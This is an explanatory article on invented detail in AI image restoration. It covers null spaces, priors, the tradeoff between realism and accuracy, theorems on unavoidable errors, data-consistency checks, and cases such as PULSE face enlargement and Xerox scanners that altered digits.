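# Invented detail in AI restoration and summarization: how to detect it and limit it

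## How restoration systems fill in what the input lacks

Image restoration turns a degraded or incomplete input into a cleaner or more detailed picture. It includes computing an image from a hospital scanner's raw measurements, removing blur from a photograph, and enlarging a small one. Many current systems use neural networks that have learned from large collections of examples what such pictures usually look like, and they fill gaps in the input from those learned patterns. The result is often right, but sometimes it is a sharp, convincing picture that shows something that was never there or omits something that was. Researchers call this realistic but false output a hallucination. Speech transcription and text summarization have a similar problem, but most of the theory comes from imaging, where researchers can write down exactly what the input lacks.

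### What the measurement leaves open

The standard description of a measurement is a single equation:

y = f(x) + e

Here x is the true object, y is the input that the restoration system receives, and e is noise. The forward model f describes how the object produces the input. *MPFlow* (2026), which presents a method for reconstructing scans, uses the same equation for partial sampling, downsampling and blurring. Restoration has to work backwards from y to x, but several different objects can produce the same y.

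Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows how this happens. An MRI scanner samples the object's spatial frequencies over time rather than recording a picture point by point. Low frequencies carry the broad shapes, and high frequencies carry the edges and small details. Sampling fewer frequencies shortens the scan, which is easier on the patient and helps with imaging moving organs such as the heart. But *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (2022) explains that it also produces a poor, aliased image, in which false patterns overlay the anatomy.

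In the fastMRI challenge, organized by Facebook AI Research and NYU Langone Health, entrants reconstructed knee scans from data cut fourfold or eightfold. According to *An Adaptive Intelligence Algorithm for Undersampled Knee MRI Reconstruction* (2020), the fourfold version kept all of the central 8% of the frequency lines, and the eightfold version kept all of the central 4%. For a scan of 320 lines, a fourfold cut would leave about 80 measured lines, about 26 of them in the centre, and 240 lines with no data.

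In a simple scanner with one receiving coil, adding any pattern made up only of frequencies on those 240 missing lines to the patient's anatomy would leave every recorded number unchanged. The set of all such patterns is the null space of the forward model. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, describe its members as "invisible" to the imaging system. *NullFlow* (2026) concludes that the measurement does not constrain this part of the image, so reconstructing it amounts to generating plausible content.

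A low-resolution photograph has a null space too. Suppose that each of its pixels is the average of a block of 16 pixels in the sharp original. Any change to the original that preserves the average of each block leaves the small photograph unchanged. Details such as the stroke of a letter on a sign or the grain of a wall can disappear this way. Newer models still have this problem. In a test reported in *OTTER* (2026), every method compared, including the paper's own, produced surface patterns that differed from the irregular texture of the original.

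Several images can fit the same measurement, so a restoration system uses a prior to choose among them. A prior is a set of assumptions, written by hand or learned from examples, about what objects usually look like. Older methods used explicit rules, such as a preference for smooth images. A neural network's prior is implicit in its training images and architecture, which makes it harder to inspect.

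The prior also narrows the possible originals to realistic ones. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "feasible set" for all realistic originals that could have produced a given input, allowing for noise. If the set holds one image, or several that hardly differ, a method has little room to invent detail. If the images differ in some important detail, any method can get that detail wrong, and the size of the set puts a lower limit on the worst-case error.

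### A two-pixel example

Suppose an instrument records only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, so its forward model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂. The reading is 100, with no noise. Suppose also that only two originals with this sum ever occur: (50, 50), a flat grey patch, and (90, 10), an edge between light and dark.

Both pairs fit the reading perfectly. Their difference, (40, −40), adds up to zero and so lies in the null space, as does every pair of the form (t, −t). A more precise instrument of the same kind would not help, since it would only return 100 with more decimal places. Putting the restored pair back through the forward model would not help either, because both pairs give 100.

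When a flat patch and an edge fit the measurement equally well, the choice between them depends only on the prior. If the two were equally common in the training images, the odds after the measurement are still even. If there were nine flat patches for every edge, the odds are nine to one for the flat patch. Choosing the flat patch is then sensible over many cases, but the prior carries no information about the particular object being measured.

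### Why realism costs accuracy

If the two candidates are equally likely, a system can return their average, (70, 30), or commit to one of them. The average misses by 20 in each pixel whichever original is true, so its squared error is always 20² + 20² = 800. A single candidate is exactly right half the time and misses by 40 in each pixel the other half, so its squared error is either 0 or 3,200, with a mean of 1,600. By this common measure, the realistic guess is twice as bad as the average.

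But the average looks wrong, because none of the possible originals has a faint edge between 70 and 30. In a real photograph, the system averages over many candidates, which produces blur.

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that the conflict is general. Distortion is the average difference between an output and its original. Perceptual quality is how closely the outputs, as a group, resemble real images, whether or not each one matches its original. One way to measure perceptual quality is to show an observer an image that is equally likely to be real or restored and ask which it is. If even the best possible observer does no better than chance, perceptual quality is perfect.

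Both measures are easy to work out for the two pixels:

| What the system returns | Mean squared error | Best observer's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always the average, (70, 30) | 800 | 100% |
| Always the flat patch, (50, 50) | 1,600 | 75% |
| One of the two originals at random | 1,600 | 50% |

In the middle row, each flat patch looks real, but over many trials an observer can distinguish the system's output from real patches. The system never returns an edge, so any edge the observer sees must be genuine.

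The theorem holds for any measure of distortion and nearly any measure of the distance between real and restored images. Some combinations of high accuracy and high realism are impossible for any algorithm, and an algorithm at the limit can improve one only by worsening the other. Blau and Michaeli also show that, for squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error. Posterior sampling, which draws an output at random according to how probable each original is given the input, has exactly twice the minimum error. This is true even when the possible originals are not equally likely. With nine flat patches to every edge, the average becomes (54, 46), with a mean squared error of 288, and the random draw has a mean squared error of 576.

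Most of that cost falls at the end. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a formula that Freirich and colleagues derived in 2021 for squared error:

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)², for P between 0 and P*

D* is the minimum error. P is the distance between the distribution of outputs and that of real images, and P* is the value of P for the average. In the even-odds example, D* and the square of P* are both 800. Going halfway to full realism means returning (60, 40) or (80, 20) at random, which gives a mean squared error of 1,000. The first half of the move to full realism therefore adds 200 to the error, and the second half adds 600. A developer who can accept slightly soft images avoids most of the added error.

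Real algorithms show the same pattern. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold, and none combined the best accuracy with the best realism. The most realistic program had about twice the mean squared error of the most accurate one (nearly √2 times the root-mean-square error). In *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024), Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues later proved that perfect realism entails at least twice the uncertainty that the loss of information makes unavoidable, where uncertainty refers to the spread of the errors rather than their average size.

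Training decides where on this curve a system ends up. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns against a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell its outputs from real images. When developers use one for restoration, the quantity that training minimizes is typically

distortion + λ × (penalty for detectable outputs)

where λ is a weight that the developer picks. In the two-pixel world the discriminator catches (70, 30) every time and can do nothing against a random choice between real originals. Once λ is large enough, it pays to be wrong half the time and undetected. Blau and Michaeli trained such a network to remove noise from images of handwritten digits. As they raised λ, the results went from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate.

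Blur is a sign that the system had little information to work with, and that sign disappears when the blur does. *Hallucination Score* (2025), a study of enlarged photographs, contrasts blurred results with those of generative models, which can be sharp, detailed and completely wrong. Nothing in the picture shows which details came from the measurement and which from the prior.

Most recent restoration models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a plausible image. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?*, had 56 people rate 7,080 images from 20 models of several kinds. Too little detail was still a more common fault than too much. GANs and models trained purely for accuracy never produced too much detail, while diffusion models and general-purpose image generators sometimes did. This finding concerns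 the amount of detail, not whether it is correct, and a GAN can add false structure without making an image look too detailed.

The tradeoff also appears in a current consumer product. Sun, Yin and Dong (2026), in *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?*, gave Google's image-editing model 12 instructions for the same restoration task. One asked for "clear facial features and realistic skin tones" and did not mention preserving the original. That instruction produced the best scores of the 12 on all three measures of realism and the worst on all three measures of agreement with the original. In a separate comparison with four specialized models, 20 people gave Nano Banana 2 the highest average rating for visual quality. They rarely marked it down for changed colours or altered backgrounds. In difficult scenes, such as dense crowds, the model sometimes added people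 who were not there. Viewers' ratings are therefore weak evidence of fidelity and may even favour invented detail.

### Added and missing structures

Hallucinations are either added, where the output shows a structure that the object does not have, or subtractive, where the output lacks a structure that the object does have. Kc, Zeng and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration give an example from computed tomography (CT) in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026). They reduced the resolution of a CT image by a factor of four and had a GAN restore it. In the output, one continuous loop of bowel had become two loops, and a plaque-like spot had appeared elsewhere. Both errors became clear only on close comparison with the original image.

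Hallucinations can be harder to recognize than ordinary artifacts because they can look like real anatomy, as the second bowel loop does. Metal implants cause streaks across a CT image, and patient movement causes characteristic distortions. Medical professionals can often recognize these as imaging errors without any reference.

The same mechanism also produces subtractive errors, which get less attention, perhaps because a missing detail is less striking than a false lesion. With the earlier prior of nine flat patches to one edge, a system that always returns the most likely original will return the flat patch. It will be right 90% of the time, but it will erase every edge.

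In one experiment, Blau and Michaeli mixed 5,400 blank images into 54,000 images of handwritten digits, added noise, and restored each image by picking the most likely original. As the noise increased, more of the results came out blank, even though only one in eleven originals was blank. Because the blanks were identical while the digits all differed, a blank was the most likely single answer whenever the noise hid the digit. This kind of restoration could erase a rare abnormality from a medical scan in much the same way.

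*A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) makes a similar distinction, using "loss" for true features that the reconstruction fails to recover and "leakage" for features that are not in the anatomy. One error can be both. If a system moves a vessel slightly to the left, it has removed a real structure and added a false one.

### Competing definitions

Researchers agree on the typical cases but not on where to draw the line, and the differences affect what a test will count.

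Bhadra and colleagues define a hallucination by its cause, as a false structure that comes from the prior. They split each image into the part that the measurement determines and the part in the null space, then compare the null-space part of the output with that of the true object. In one simulated scan, which used a third of the frequencies, all three reconstruction methods produced the same false structure. The researchers did not count it as a hallucination because it came from noise they had added to the signal, but they did count the fine structures that two of the methods had smoothed away, because the prior had caused that loss.

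Iagaru and colleagues define hallucination without reference to its cause. The output with the false detail must still be realistic, meaning that it belongs to the set of images that could occur, and the output must match this false version more closely than the true object. The detail must also matter for the task, which they account for by choosing a suitable distance measure, such as one that compares only a region of interest. They concede that hallucination is "a fuzzy concept itself" and that no single threshold will separate false details from harmless differences.

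*Hallucination Score* defines hallucination partly by what a viewer would notice. Content that could not plausibly have been present in the low-resolution input is always a hallucination. Other departures from the original count to the extent that a person would recognize them as anomalous, which the study has a multimodal language model grade on a five-point scale. Garbled lettering and changed faces count heavily, but invented texture is acceptable if nobody would notice it as out of place.

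The first half of that definition matches what *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) calls intrinsic, meaning false content that contradicts the measurement. False content that agrees with the measurement is called extrinsic. In the two-pixel example, an output of (90, 30) would be intrinsic because it sums to 120 instead of the measured 100. Returning (90, 10) for a flat patch would be extrinsic, and comparing it with the measurement would not reveal the error because it also sums to 100.

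The definitions disagree about the blurred average. If the true pair is (50, 50) and the system returns (70, 30), the null-space part of the output is (20, −20), while that of the true pair is (0, 0). Under Bhadra and colleagues' definition, this mismatch is a hallucination because it comes from the prior. Under Iagaru and colleagues' definition it is not, because (70, 30) is not a realistic original. *Hallucination Score* states that a blurry image can be poor without containing hallucinations.

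An invented wall texture in an enlarged photograph is a hallucination under the first definition. Under the second, whether it counts as one depends on whether anyone needs the texture to be right. Under the third, it is acceptable if it blends in. The third definition suits holiday pictures but is a poor fit for scans or evidence, where false detail that blends in is the most dangerous kind. The plain meaning of hallucination, realistic but false content, is closest to Iagaru and colleagues' definition and excludes visible blur.

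Labels of hallucinated detail can be unreliable even when the definition is settled. Kim and colleagues asked two experts to mark hallucinated patches in 50 images. The experts' agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.60 that the researchers consider the minimum for usable labels. Two published hallucination rates are therefore hard to compare unless they are based on the same definition and labelling procedure.

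## Calculating how much the input leaves undetermined

The input alone sets a minimum on a restoration system's error, and a tester can estimate that minimum before choosing a system. The tester needs the forward model, a limit on the noise, a collection of realistic originals and a measure of distance between images. The estimate doesn't use any system's outputs, so nobody has to label hallucinations by eye.

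### The half-diameter bound

The diameter of a feasible set is the distance between its two most different members. Iagaru and colleagues use it to measure how ambiguous a single input is. The largest diameter across all possible inputs is the worst-case kernel size ("kernel" is another word for null space).

Any method that returns one image per input must, for some possible original, err by at least half the diameter. The proof is short:

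1. For an input y, let a and b be the two members of the feasible set that lie farthest apart, at distance D.
2. Either original could have produced y. The method receives the same input in both cases, so it returns the same image, z.
3. The distance from a to z plus the distance from z to b is at least D, because a detour is never shorter than the direct route.
4. Two distances that add up to at least D cannot both be smaller than D/2. The error is therefore at least D/2 for a or for b.

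The proof assumes that the method has no information about the object beyond y, that the distance satisfies the triangle inequality (the detour rule in step 3), and that both originals are possible. It assumes nothing about training or architecture, and the forward model can be nonlinear. The same minimum applies to a method that returns several images per input if the tester scores it by its worst image.

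In the two-pixel example, the distance between the candidates (50, 50) and (90, 10) is √(40² + 40²), or about 56.6, so the unavoidable error is half that, about 28.3. The average, (70, 30), has this error, whereas returning either candidate risks an error of 56.6.

For some feasible sets, even the best single answer has a larger error than the bound. If three possible originals are all a Euclidean distance D apart, the best single answer is about 0.58D from each of them.

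The diameter measures how wrong an output can be, but not how often that happens. If flat patches outnumber edges by nine to one, the diameter is still 56.6. The worst-case kernel size also doesn't show differences between inputs. Suppose (30, 30) is the only realistic original with a sum of 60. Then the diameter for a reading of 60 is zero, and a method can restore that patch exactly, but the worst-case kernel size is still 56.6 because of the reading of 100.

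Noise enlarges feasible sets. If the noise is always smaller than ε, two originals can produce the same input whenever their noise-free measurements are less than 2ε apart. An instrument can therefore leave a lot undetermined even if it has no null space. For example, some deblurring problems are ill-conditioned, meaning that very different sharp images produce almost the same blurred one.

The choice of distance matters too. In a 320 by 320 pixel scan, a 10 by 10 pixel lesion covers about 0.1% of the image, so its presence or absence barely changes a distance averaged over the whole image. Comparing images only within a region of interest avoids this, and the half-diameter bound still holds.

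### How accuracy on one image causes errors on another

*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020; final version in *SIAM Review*, 2025) explains how high accuracy on some images can force errors on others. Its theorems cover linear forward models, and most apply to any method, with or without a neural network.

The first theorem concerns a detail that barely affects the measurement. Suppose a method restores an image containing a lesion to within δ, and the lesion changes the measurement by at most δ. Suppose also that the method has sensitivity L, meaning its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If the same image is measured without the lesion, with noise of at most δ, the new input differs from the old one by at most 2δ, so the output changes by at most 2Lδ. Adding the original error of δ puts the new output within (1 + 2L)δ of the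 image with the lesion. If the lesion is much larger than that, the method has added it to a healthy scan.

In the two-pixel example, let δ be 1 and the sensitivity L be 2. If a method restores the edge (90, 10) to within 1, then its output for a flat patch with any reading from 99 to 101 will be within 5 of that edge. The true patch is 56.6 away from the edge. Lowering L does not help, because it keeps the output even closer to the false edge.

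Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a network to restore a brain image from 20% of its frequencies. The image contained two artificial details. A drawing of Mickey Mouse lay in the null space, while a thumb clearly affected the measurement. Given measurements of the same brain without either detail, the network added the Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. A CT network they had trained on an image containing the letters "SIAM" also added the letters to a clean scan. Because the researchers planted these details in the training images, the experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

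Sampling a quarter of the frequencies in an MRI scan of 256 by 256 pixels leaves a null space of 49,152 dimensions, so many such details are possible. The theorem also states that a network that transfers the detail always exists. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the network in the proof ignores its input and always returns the same image.

The next theorem extends the argument from one image to a training set. It assumes that a method of sensitivity L restores every image in some finite set to within δ, and that some detail has a measurement no larger than δ/(4L). Gottschling and colleagues construct infinitely many larger collections that contain the original set. For every added image, the output differs from the truth by the detail, to within 2δ. If at most a fraction q of cases come from the original set, the method therefore fails in at least 1 − q of cases.

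In the proof, the added images are copies of one familiar image with the detail inserted, and the method leaves the detail out, returning approximately the familiar image. The hallucination is therefore an omission, like a missed lesion. The researchers build each collection to make the method fail, so a hospital cannot use the theorem to determine whether its own patients form such a collection. But the original set can include the test images as well as the training images, so excellent test scores cannot rule the problem out.

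For each of these collections, Gottschling and colleagues also describe an algorithm that restores every image to within δ. It chooses a different network for each input and requires noise-free measurements and a complete description of the collection, neither of which is available in a clinic. Still, the result shows that these errors come from missing information about the possible originals, not from a limit on what networks can compute.

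A further theorem concerns two images that a method restores well although their measurements hardly differ. Suppose that the measurements are at most η apart and that a continuous method restores both images to within η. Some input change no larger than η must then change the output by at least

(distance between the images − 2η) / η

times as much. Imagine a two-pixel instrument that is slightly less sensitive to the second pixel, so that it records x₁ + 0.99x₂. The flat patch now gives 99.5 and the edge gives 99.9. The null space no longer contains their difference, and a method could in principle tell them apart. To restore both to within 0.4, however, it would have to magnify a change in the reading about 139 times. Noise of 0.4 could then turn a flat patch into an edge.

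The same instability arises if the method restores one of the two images well and the other badly, as long as its two outputs are far apart. *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, by Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues, analyses the tradeoff between accuracy and stability for linear imaging problems that are not underdetermined, and confirms that the tradeoff does not depend on missing measurements.

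Gottschling and colleagues conclude that these failures "are not rare events", but the theorem behind this is more limited. For random noise that can take any value, it guarantees only that the probability of failure is above zero. The probability can be as close to 1 as desired if the noise follows a suitable Gaussian distribution, but the mean of that distribution is itself a small harmful disturbance. The theorem also gives no size for the required noise, although in a second version with stricter assumptions, the noise can shrink as the number of measurements grows. The experiments are more direct evidence. In one, ordinary zero-mean Gaussian noise caused an MRI network to erase a feature from an image.

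Their last theorem shows that training on examples may never find the method with the smallest worst-case error. In the two-pixel world, that method returns (70, 30) for a reading of 100, but (70, 30) is never an original, so it never appears in the training data. A network trained only on flat patches can reach a training error of zero, but its error on an edge is then 56.6, twice the minimum worst-case error. The general theorem assumes noise-free measurements, originals of limited size, a training error below a set threshold, and a method whose sensitivity is low relative to the forward model (L times the model's smallest singular value must be below 1). Under these conditions, there are infinitely many collections of images for which a small training error rules out the best worst-case method. For other collections, no method of this kind can achieve a small error on every image.

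The first three theorems usually do not apply to older methods that rely on sparsity, the assumption that a few numbers can describe an image well. Gottschling and colleagues explain that this exception requires a forward model under which sparse images with similar measurements are themselves similar, which means the feasible sets must already be small. If the real images are not sparse, or the forward model lacks this property, the methods lose this protection, and the paper cites several studies in which such methods also proved fragile.

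### Limits for consistent and realistic outputs

Iagaru and colleagues extend this work to nonlinear forward models. They assume that the forward model is continuous, that the noise is additive and always smaller than ε, and that the possible originals are bounded in size. Most of their results also require the method's outputs to be realistic, as in their definition of hallucination, and consistent, meaning that applying the forward model to them reproduces the input to within ε.

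The formal version of that definition uses a threshold, η. A method transfers a false detail at that threshold if, for every noise value in a specified set, its output is within η of the image with the detail and at least η from the true image. For at least one of those noise values, the output must also match the image with the detail exactly. If a method returns several images, the distance is measured from the one farthest from the comparison image.

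A consistent method can invent only details that barely affect the instrument's measurements. Both the true image and the false one must reproduce the input to within ε, so their noise-free measurements can differ by at most 2ε. If a feature in a consistent output would have changed the measurement by much more than 2ε, the method cannot have invented it.

The main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for transfer, for thresholds up to half the size of the detail. A consistent method with realistic outputs adds a detail to an image that lacks it exactly when the method is too accurate on the image that contains it. This means that its error on the image with the detail stays within η for all the corresponding noise values and is zero for at least one. Noise values correspond when they make the two images produce identical inputs, so the theorem nearly restates the definition.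 It is useful in practice because a tester can check accuracy on the image with the detail without knowing which of the two was the true original.

For consistent and realistic outputs, the diameter is also an upper limit on the error. Such an output belongs to the feasible set, as does the true original, so the two cannot be farther apart than the diameter. The two-pixel example shows why both properties are necessary:

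| Output for a reading of 100 | Consistent | Realistic | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 30) | Yes | No | 28.3 |
| (50, 50) | Yes | Yes | 56.6 |
| (100, 0) | Yes | No | 70.7 |
| (30, 30) | No | Yes | 63.2 |

Only (50, 50) has both properties, and its largest possible error equals the diameter. The outputs (100, 0) and (30, 30) each lack one property, and their errors can exceed the diameter. Across all inputs, no consistent and realistic method can transfer a detail larger than the worst-case kernel size. This guarantee would be valuable if a tester could calculate that size exactly.

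Another theorem proves that some transfer of detail is inevitable. It applies to any method with realistic outputs, for an input whose feasible set has a diameter above zero and for any threshold η below half that diameter. The method must also meet one of two conditions:

- **Very stable:** one of the images it returns for the input stays within η of everything it returns when the input changes by any possible amount of noise.
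- **Consistent and tightly concentrated:** its outputs reproduce the input to within the noise, and the images it returns for that input are all within η of one another.

A method that returns a single image is always tightly concentrated, so the theorem applies to it if it is also consistent and realistic. The reasoning is the same as for the half-diameter bound: wherever the output lies, some member of the feasible set is more than η away, and that member could have been the true original. The theorem therefore guarantees a false detail for at least one possible original, but not necessarily for the object that was measured.

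A method can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of its conditions. Returning (70, 30) gives up realism. Returning both (50, 50) and (90, 10) gives up concentration, but at least tells the user that the input doesn't settle the answer. Stability alone does not prevent errors. A method that returns (50, 50) for every reading near 100 will make the same mistake each time it measures the same edge, so agreement between repeat scans is not evidence that the result is correct. For this reason, Iagaru and colleagues doubt that training on noisy measurements prevents hallucinations, although other researchers recommend it.

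The limit applies to every method of this kind, so a better network cannot remove it. The feasible sets have to shrink. A hospital could shrink them by sampling more frequencies or reducing the noise. It could also restrict the system to a narrower range of patients if it has good grounds for excluding the rest.

### Estimating the diameter from examples

Nobody has a complete list of realistic brain scans, so the exact diameter is usually out of reach. Iagaru and colleagues estimate it from a dataset of example originals:

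1. Apply the forward model to every example to obtain its noise-free measurement. If the forward model is unknown, recorded pairs of originals and measurements can take its place.
2. For each input of interest, keep the examples whose measurements match it to within the noise.
3. Calculate the distance between every pair of examples that remain.
4. Take the largest distance as the estimated diameter. Half of it is a minimum worst-case error for any method.

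The algorithm also identifies the two examples that are farthest apart, and an expert should look at them. A large diameter may not matter if they differ only in harmless texture, but if one contains a tumour and the other does not, the input is not enough to make the diagnosis. When no example matches the input, the algorithm provides no information about that input.

The estimate converges to the true diameter as the dataset grows, under conditions that are hard to verify in practice. The examples must be independent random draws from a distribution that gives every region of possible originals some chance of appearing. The distance must also be measured over the whole image, so the convergence proof does not apply to distances measured only over a region of interest.

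The estimate converges from below, because adding an example can increase the largest distance but never reduce it. A large estimate therefore proves that the input is ambiguous, provided that the examples are realistic and the noise limit is correct. If the tester sets the noise limit too high, the algorithm will match examples that the instrument could tell apart, and the estimate may be too large. A small estimate is only weak evidence that the input is unambiguous, because the dataset may lack an example that would have increased it.

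Rare originals make this worse. Suppose that one in ten patches with a sum of 100 is an edge. A random sample of ten such patches will contain no edge about 35% of the time, and the algorithm will then give a diameter of zero instead of 56.6. If only one in 10,000 is an edge, a sample of 10,000 will contain none about 37% of the time. The estimate is least reliable for rare abnormalities, which are often the reason for the scan.

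### Tests on digits, satellite images and brain scans

Iagaru and colleagues first tested the theory on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. They blurred the images and shrank them from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12, then trained three copies of a network to enlarge them again, with noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. They left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. They inspected each network's first 100 test results by eye and found no hallucinations at noise level 0, some at 0.3, and more serious and more frequent ones at 0.6. For example, one network turned a 4 into a 9.

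The theory predicts this pattern. The closest small images in the collection were between 0.2 and 0.4 apart, so noise of 0.3 was enough to make some of them indistinguishable. The missing digits cannot be the whole explanation, because the network without noise had never seen them either and still restored them accurately. But the test was small, used one type of network, and relied on visual judgement for the count.

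At noise level 0, the estimated worst-case kernel size was also zero, because no two digits in the collection shrank to exactly the same small image. This result applies only to the collection, not to handwriting in general. A small image has 144 values and the original has 784, so many different patterns of ink must shrink to the same small image, and some of them may well be plausible digits.

The satellite test used images from Sentinel-2, a European Earth-observation mission. The task was to enlarge them fourfold, reducing the pixel width from 10 metres to 2.5 metres. The dataset had only 179 pairs of images, too few for two entire scenes to match, so the researchers cut the sharp images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each corresponding to 4 by 4 pixels in the input. This gave more than 160,000 patches, enough to find different originals that matched the same input.

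They then compared the estimated diameters with the errors of a diffusion model, using the first image it produced for each input. For each patch, they measured the output's distance from each of the two candidates farthest apart and recorded the larger distance. This can never be less than half the estimated diameter, so the test could only show how close the errors came to that minimum. In a random sample of 1,000 patches, the errors came very close. The model's outputs tended to lie near the middle of the feasible set, which Iagaru and colleagues interpret as a sign that it was avoiding sharp detail. In the two-pixel example, this corresponds to an output like (70, 30).

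Because the method works on patches, it may overstate how ambiguous the full image is. A patch can match its own small input and still be implausible in the surrounding scene. For example, one of the candidates showed farmland in the middle of a forest, which was consistent with the input but unlikely.

The search found no usable pairs in brain scans from fastMRI. The researchers used more than 16,500 slices and simulated an eightfold acceleration that kept 22 central frequency lines. They did not know the right noise limit, so they looked for the pairs of slices with the most similar measurements and asked whether noise could explain the remaining difference. As a check, they ran both measurements through a trained network. Even for the closest pairs, each reconstruction contained details found only in its own original, so the measurements were still distinguishable.

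To test the bound anyway, they made artificial pairs by replacing the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, with one from another scan. They adjusted the replacement so that the measurement barely changed. They kept 1,686 of the 2,000 pairs, discarding those whose measurements were too different, those with an inconsistent reconstruction, and those whose two reconstructions differed too much relative to the detail. The retained pairs are therefore the ones that best fit the theory's assumptions.

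The test used a U-Net, a common network design for image processing. The network's worst-case error within the ventricle region was rarely as low as half the estimated diameter, but it was of the same order of magnitude. The network usually produced a ventricle that matched neither candidate. The estimated diameter was not an upper limit on the error, because each feasible set contained only two images and the real sets are certainly larger.

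The researchers also simulated a scanner with one receiving coil, whereas the original scans used several. Extra coils provide more information, so these figures may overstate how much a clinical scan at the same acceleration leaves undetermined.

The search failed because 16,500 slices are far too few to contain two different brains that happen to agree on every measured frequency. Accelerated brain scans are still ambiguous, since the researchers could construct realistic alternatives by hand for the same data. A tester who runs this search on full-size medical images should expect to find nothing, and should not treat that as a reason to approve the system.

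## Checking an output against its own input

A tester can check an output by calculating what the instrument would have recorded if the output were the true object. The result should be close to the actual input. If it is not, either the output or the tester's description of the instrument is wrong. A match is weaker evidence, because the output may still contain false detail in the null space, the part of the object that the instrument cannot record, and such detail does not affect the comparison.

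### The data-consistency test

The test has three steps:

1. Apply the forward model to the output. This gives the noise-free measurement that the instrument would have made if the output were the true object.
2. Subtract the actual input. The difference is the residual.
3. Compare the residual with the noise. If the noise could not plausibly be that large, the output fails.

In the two-pixel example, an output of (90, 30) for a reading of 100 leaves a residual of 20. If the noise is never larger than 1, the output must be wrong.

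Real noise is usually random and has no strict limit, so the tester has to work out its typical size. Suppose an input of 100 by 100 pixels has independent noise of about 2 grey levels per pixel. Squaring the noise in each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root gives about 200. The true object would leave a residual of about this size. A much larger residual is a sign of error, while a much smaller one suggests the system has copied the noise into the picture as if it were detail.

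A single total can hide a local error. Suppose the prediction is off by 10 grey levels in a block of 5 by 5 input pixels, as might happen if the system changed a character on a sign. The total rises only from 200 to about 206, and a tester who knows the noise level to within 5% would miss it. In a picture of the residual, the block would stand out at five times the noise, so it is worth checking the picture as well as the total.

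A wrong forward model can also cause an output to fail the check, and it can let errors through. If the model leaves out a distortion that the instrument adds to the signal, an output can reproduce that distortion and pass. The false structure that Bhadra and colleagues traced to noise in the simulated signal is an error of this kind.

If the forward model is right, software can repair a failed output by moving it to the nearest image that fits the input. For (90, 30), that is (80, 20). The repair reduces the error from 20 to 14.1 if the original was the edge (90, 10), and from 44.7 to 42.4 if it was the flat patch (50, 50). In the second case, though, most of the false edge remains.

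Many systems already make this correction, or penalize the residual during training or reconstruction. These systems should pass the test by design, so a pass mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

### Realistic faces that match the pixels

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) presents a program for enlarging photographs of faces that is built around this test. The program uses StyleGAN, a network that Nvidia researchers had trained to generate realistic faces. It starts from a random face, shrinks it, measures the difference from the input and adjusts the face to reduce the difference. It repeats this for 100 steps, which takes about five seconds, and usually ends with a sharp face that shrinks to almost exactly the input.

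The largest enlargement was from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. The input has 256 numbers per colour channel and the output has 1,048,576, so all but 256 of the output's dimensions lie in the null space. A different random start can lead to a different face, and Menon and colleagues show several clearly different faces that shrink to the same small image. In their information sheet for the program, they warn that it makes "imaginary faces of people who do not exist" and will not help identify the original person.

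Looking at the results did not expose the problem either. In a test at eightfold enlargement, 40 people rated image quality from 1 to 5. PULSE scored 3.60, close to the 3.74 for real photographs and well above the 2.92 for the best competing program. Every image matched its input within the researchers' tolerance. Yet PULSE's faces were further from the originals than the blurry results of ordinary interpolation. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio was 22.0 decibels against 23.4 for interpolation (higher is closer), which means roughly 38% more squared error. Menon and colleagues did not design PULSE to minimize this error, and they consider the measure irrelevant to their aim of producing realistic faces that fit the input.

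StyleGAN's prior determines which of the many matching faces PULSE finds. Menon and colleagues noticed a bias towards white faces and cite an earlier analysis in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white and 10.1% were Black. They checked how often PULSE found a matching face for 100 photographs from each of several groups. The success rate was 79.2% for Black people, 83.4% for white people and 90.2% for Latino or Hispanic people. They concluded that these differences were probably not the main cause of the bias. A success means only that the output matches the input when shrunk, so a program could turn every Black person in a test set white and still have a success rate of 100%.

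The first public version of PULSE also gave no warning when its search ended without a matching face. A product that runs a data-consistency test should tell the user when an output fails, because a failed output can look as convincing as one that passes.

### Changed digits in scanned documents

Software can produce plausible false content without a neural network, and even when no measurements are missing. In 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel reported in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that Xerox office machines were changing digits. In his scan of a construction plan, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as only 14. In a cost table, a 65 had become an 85. The false digits were as crisp as the real ones. Text recognition was switched off, so the machines were not misreading characters and retyping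 them.

The cause was compression. The software cut the page into small pieces, grouped pieces that looked alike, and stored one piece from each group to use in place of the others. If it put a 6 in the same group as an 8, it could print a perfect 8 where the 6 had been. The two digits differ by only a short stroke. If that stroke covers 15 pixels of a 600-pixel piece, the pieces are 97.5% identical, and software with a loose similarity threshold will treat them as the same symbol.

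A lossless version of the method also stores the difference between each original piece and its replacement, then uses it to correct the copy. This difference is the residual of a data-consistency test whose forward model is that the copy should equal the page. Xerox's software apparently skipped this correction. Unlike PULSE, the scanner had all the information it needed to get the digits right, and comparing the copy with the page would have exposed every substitution.

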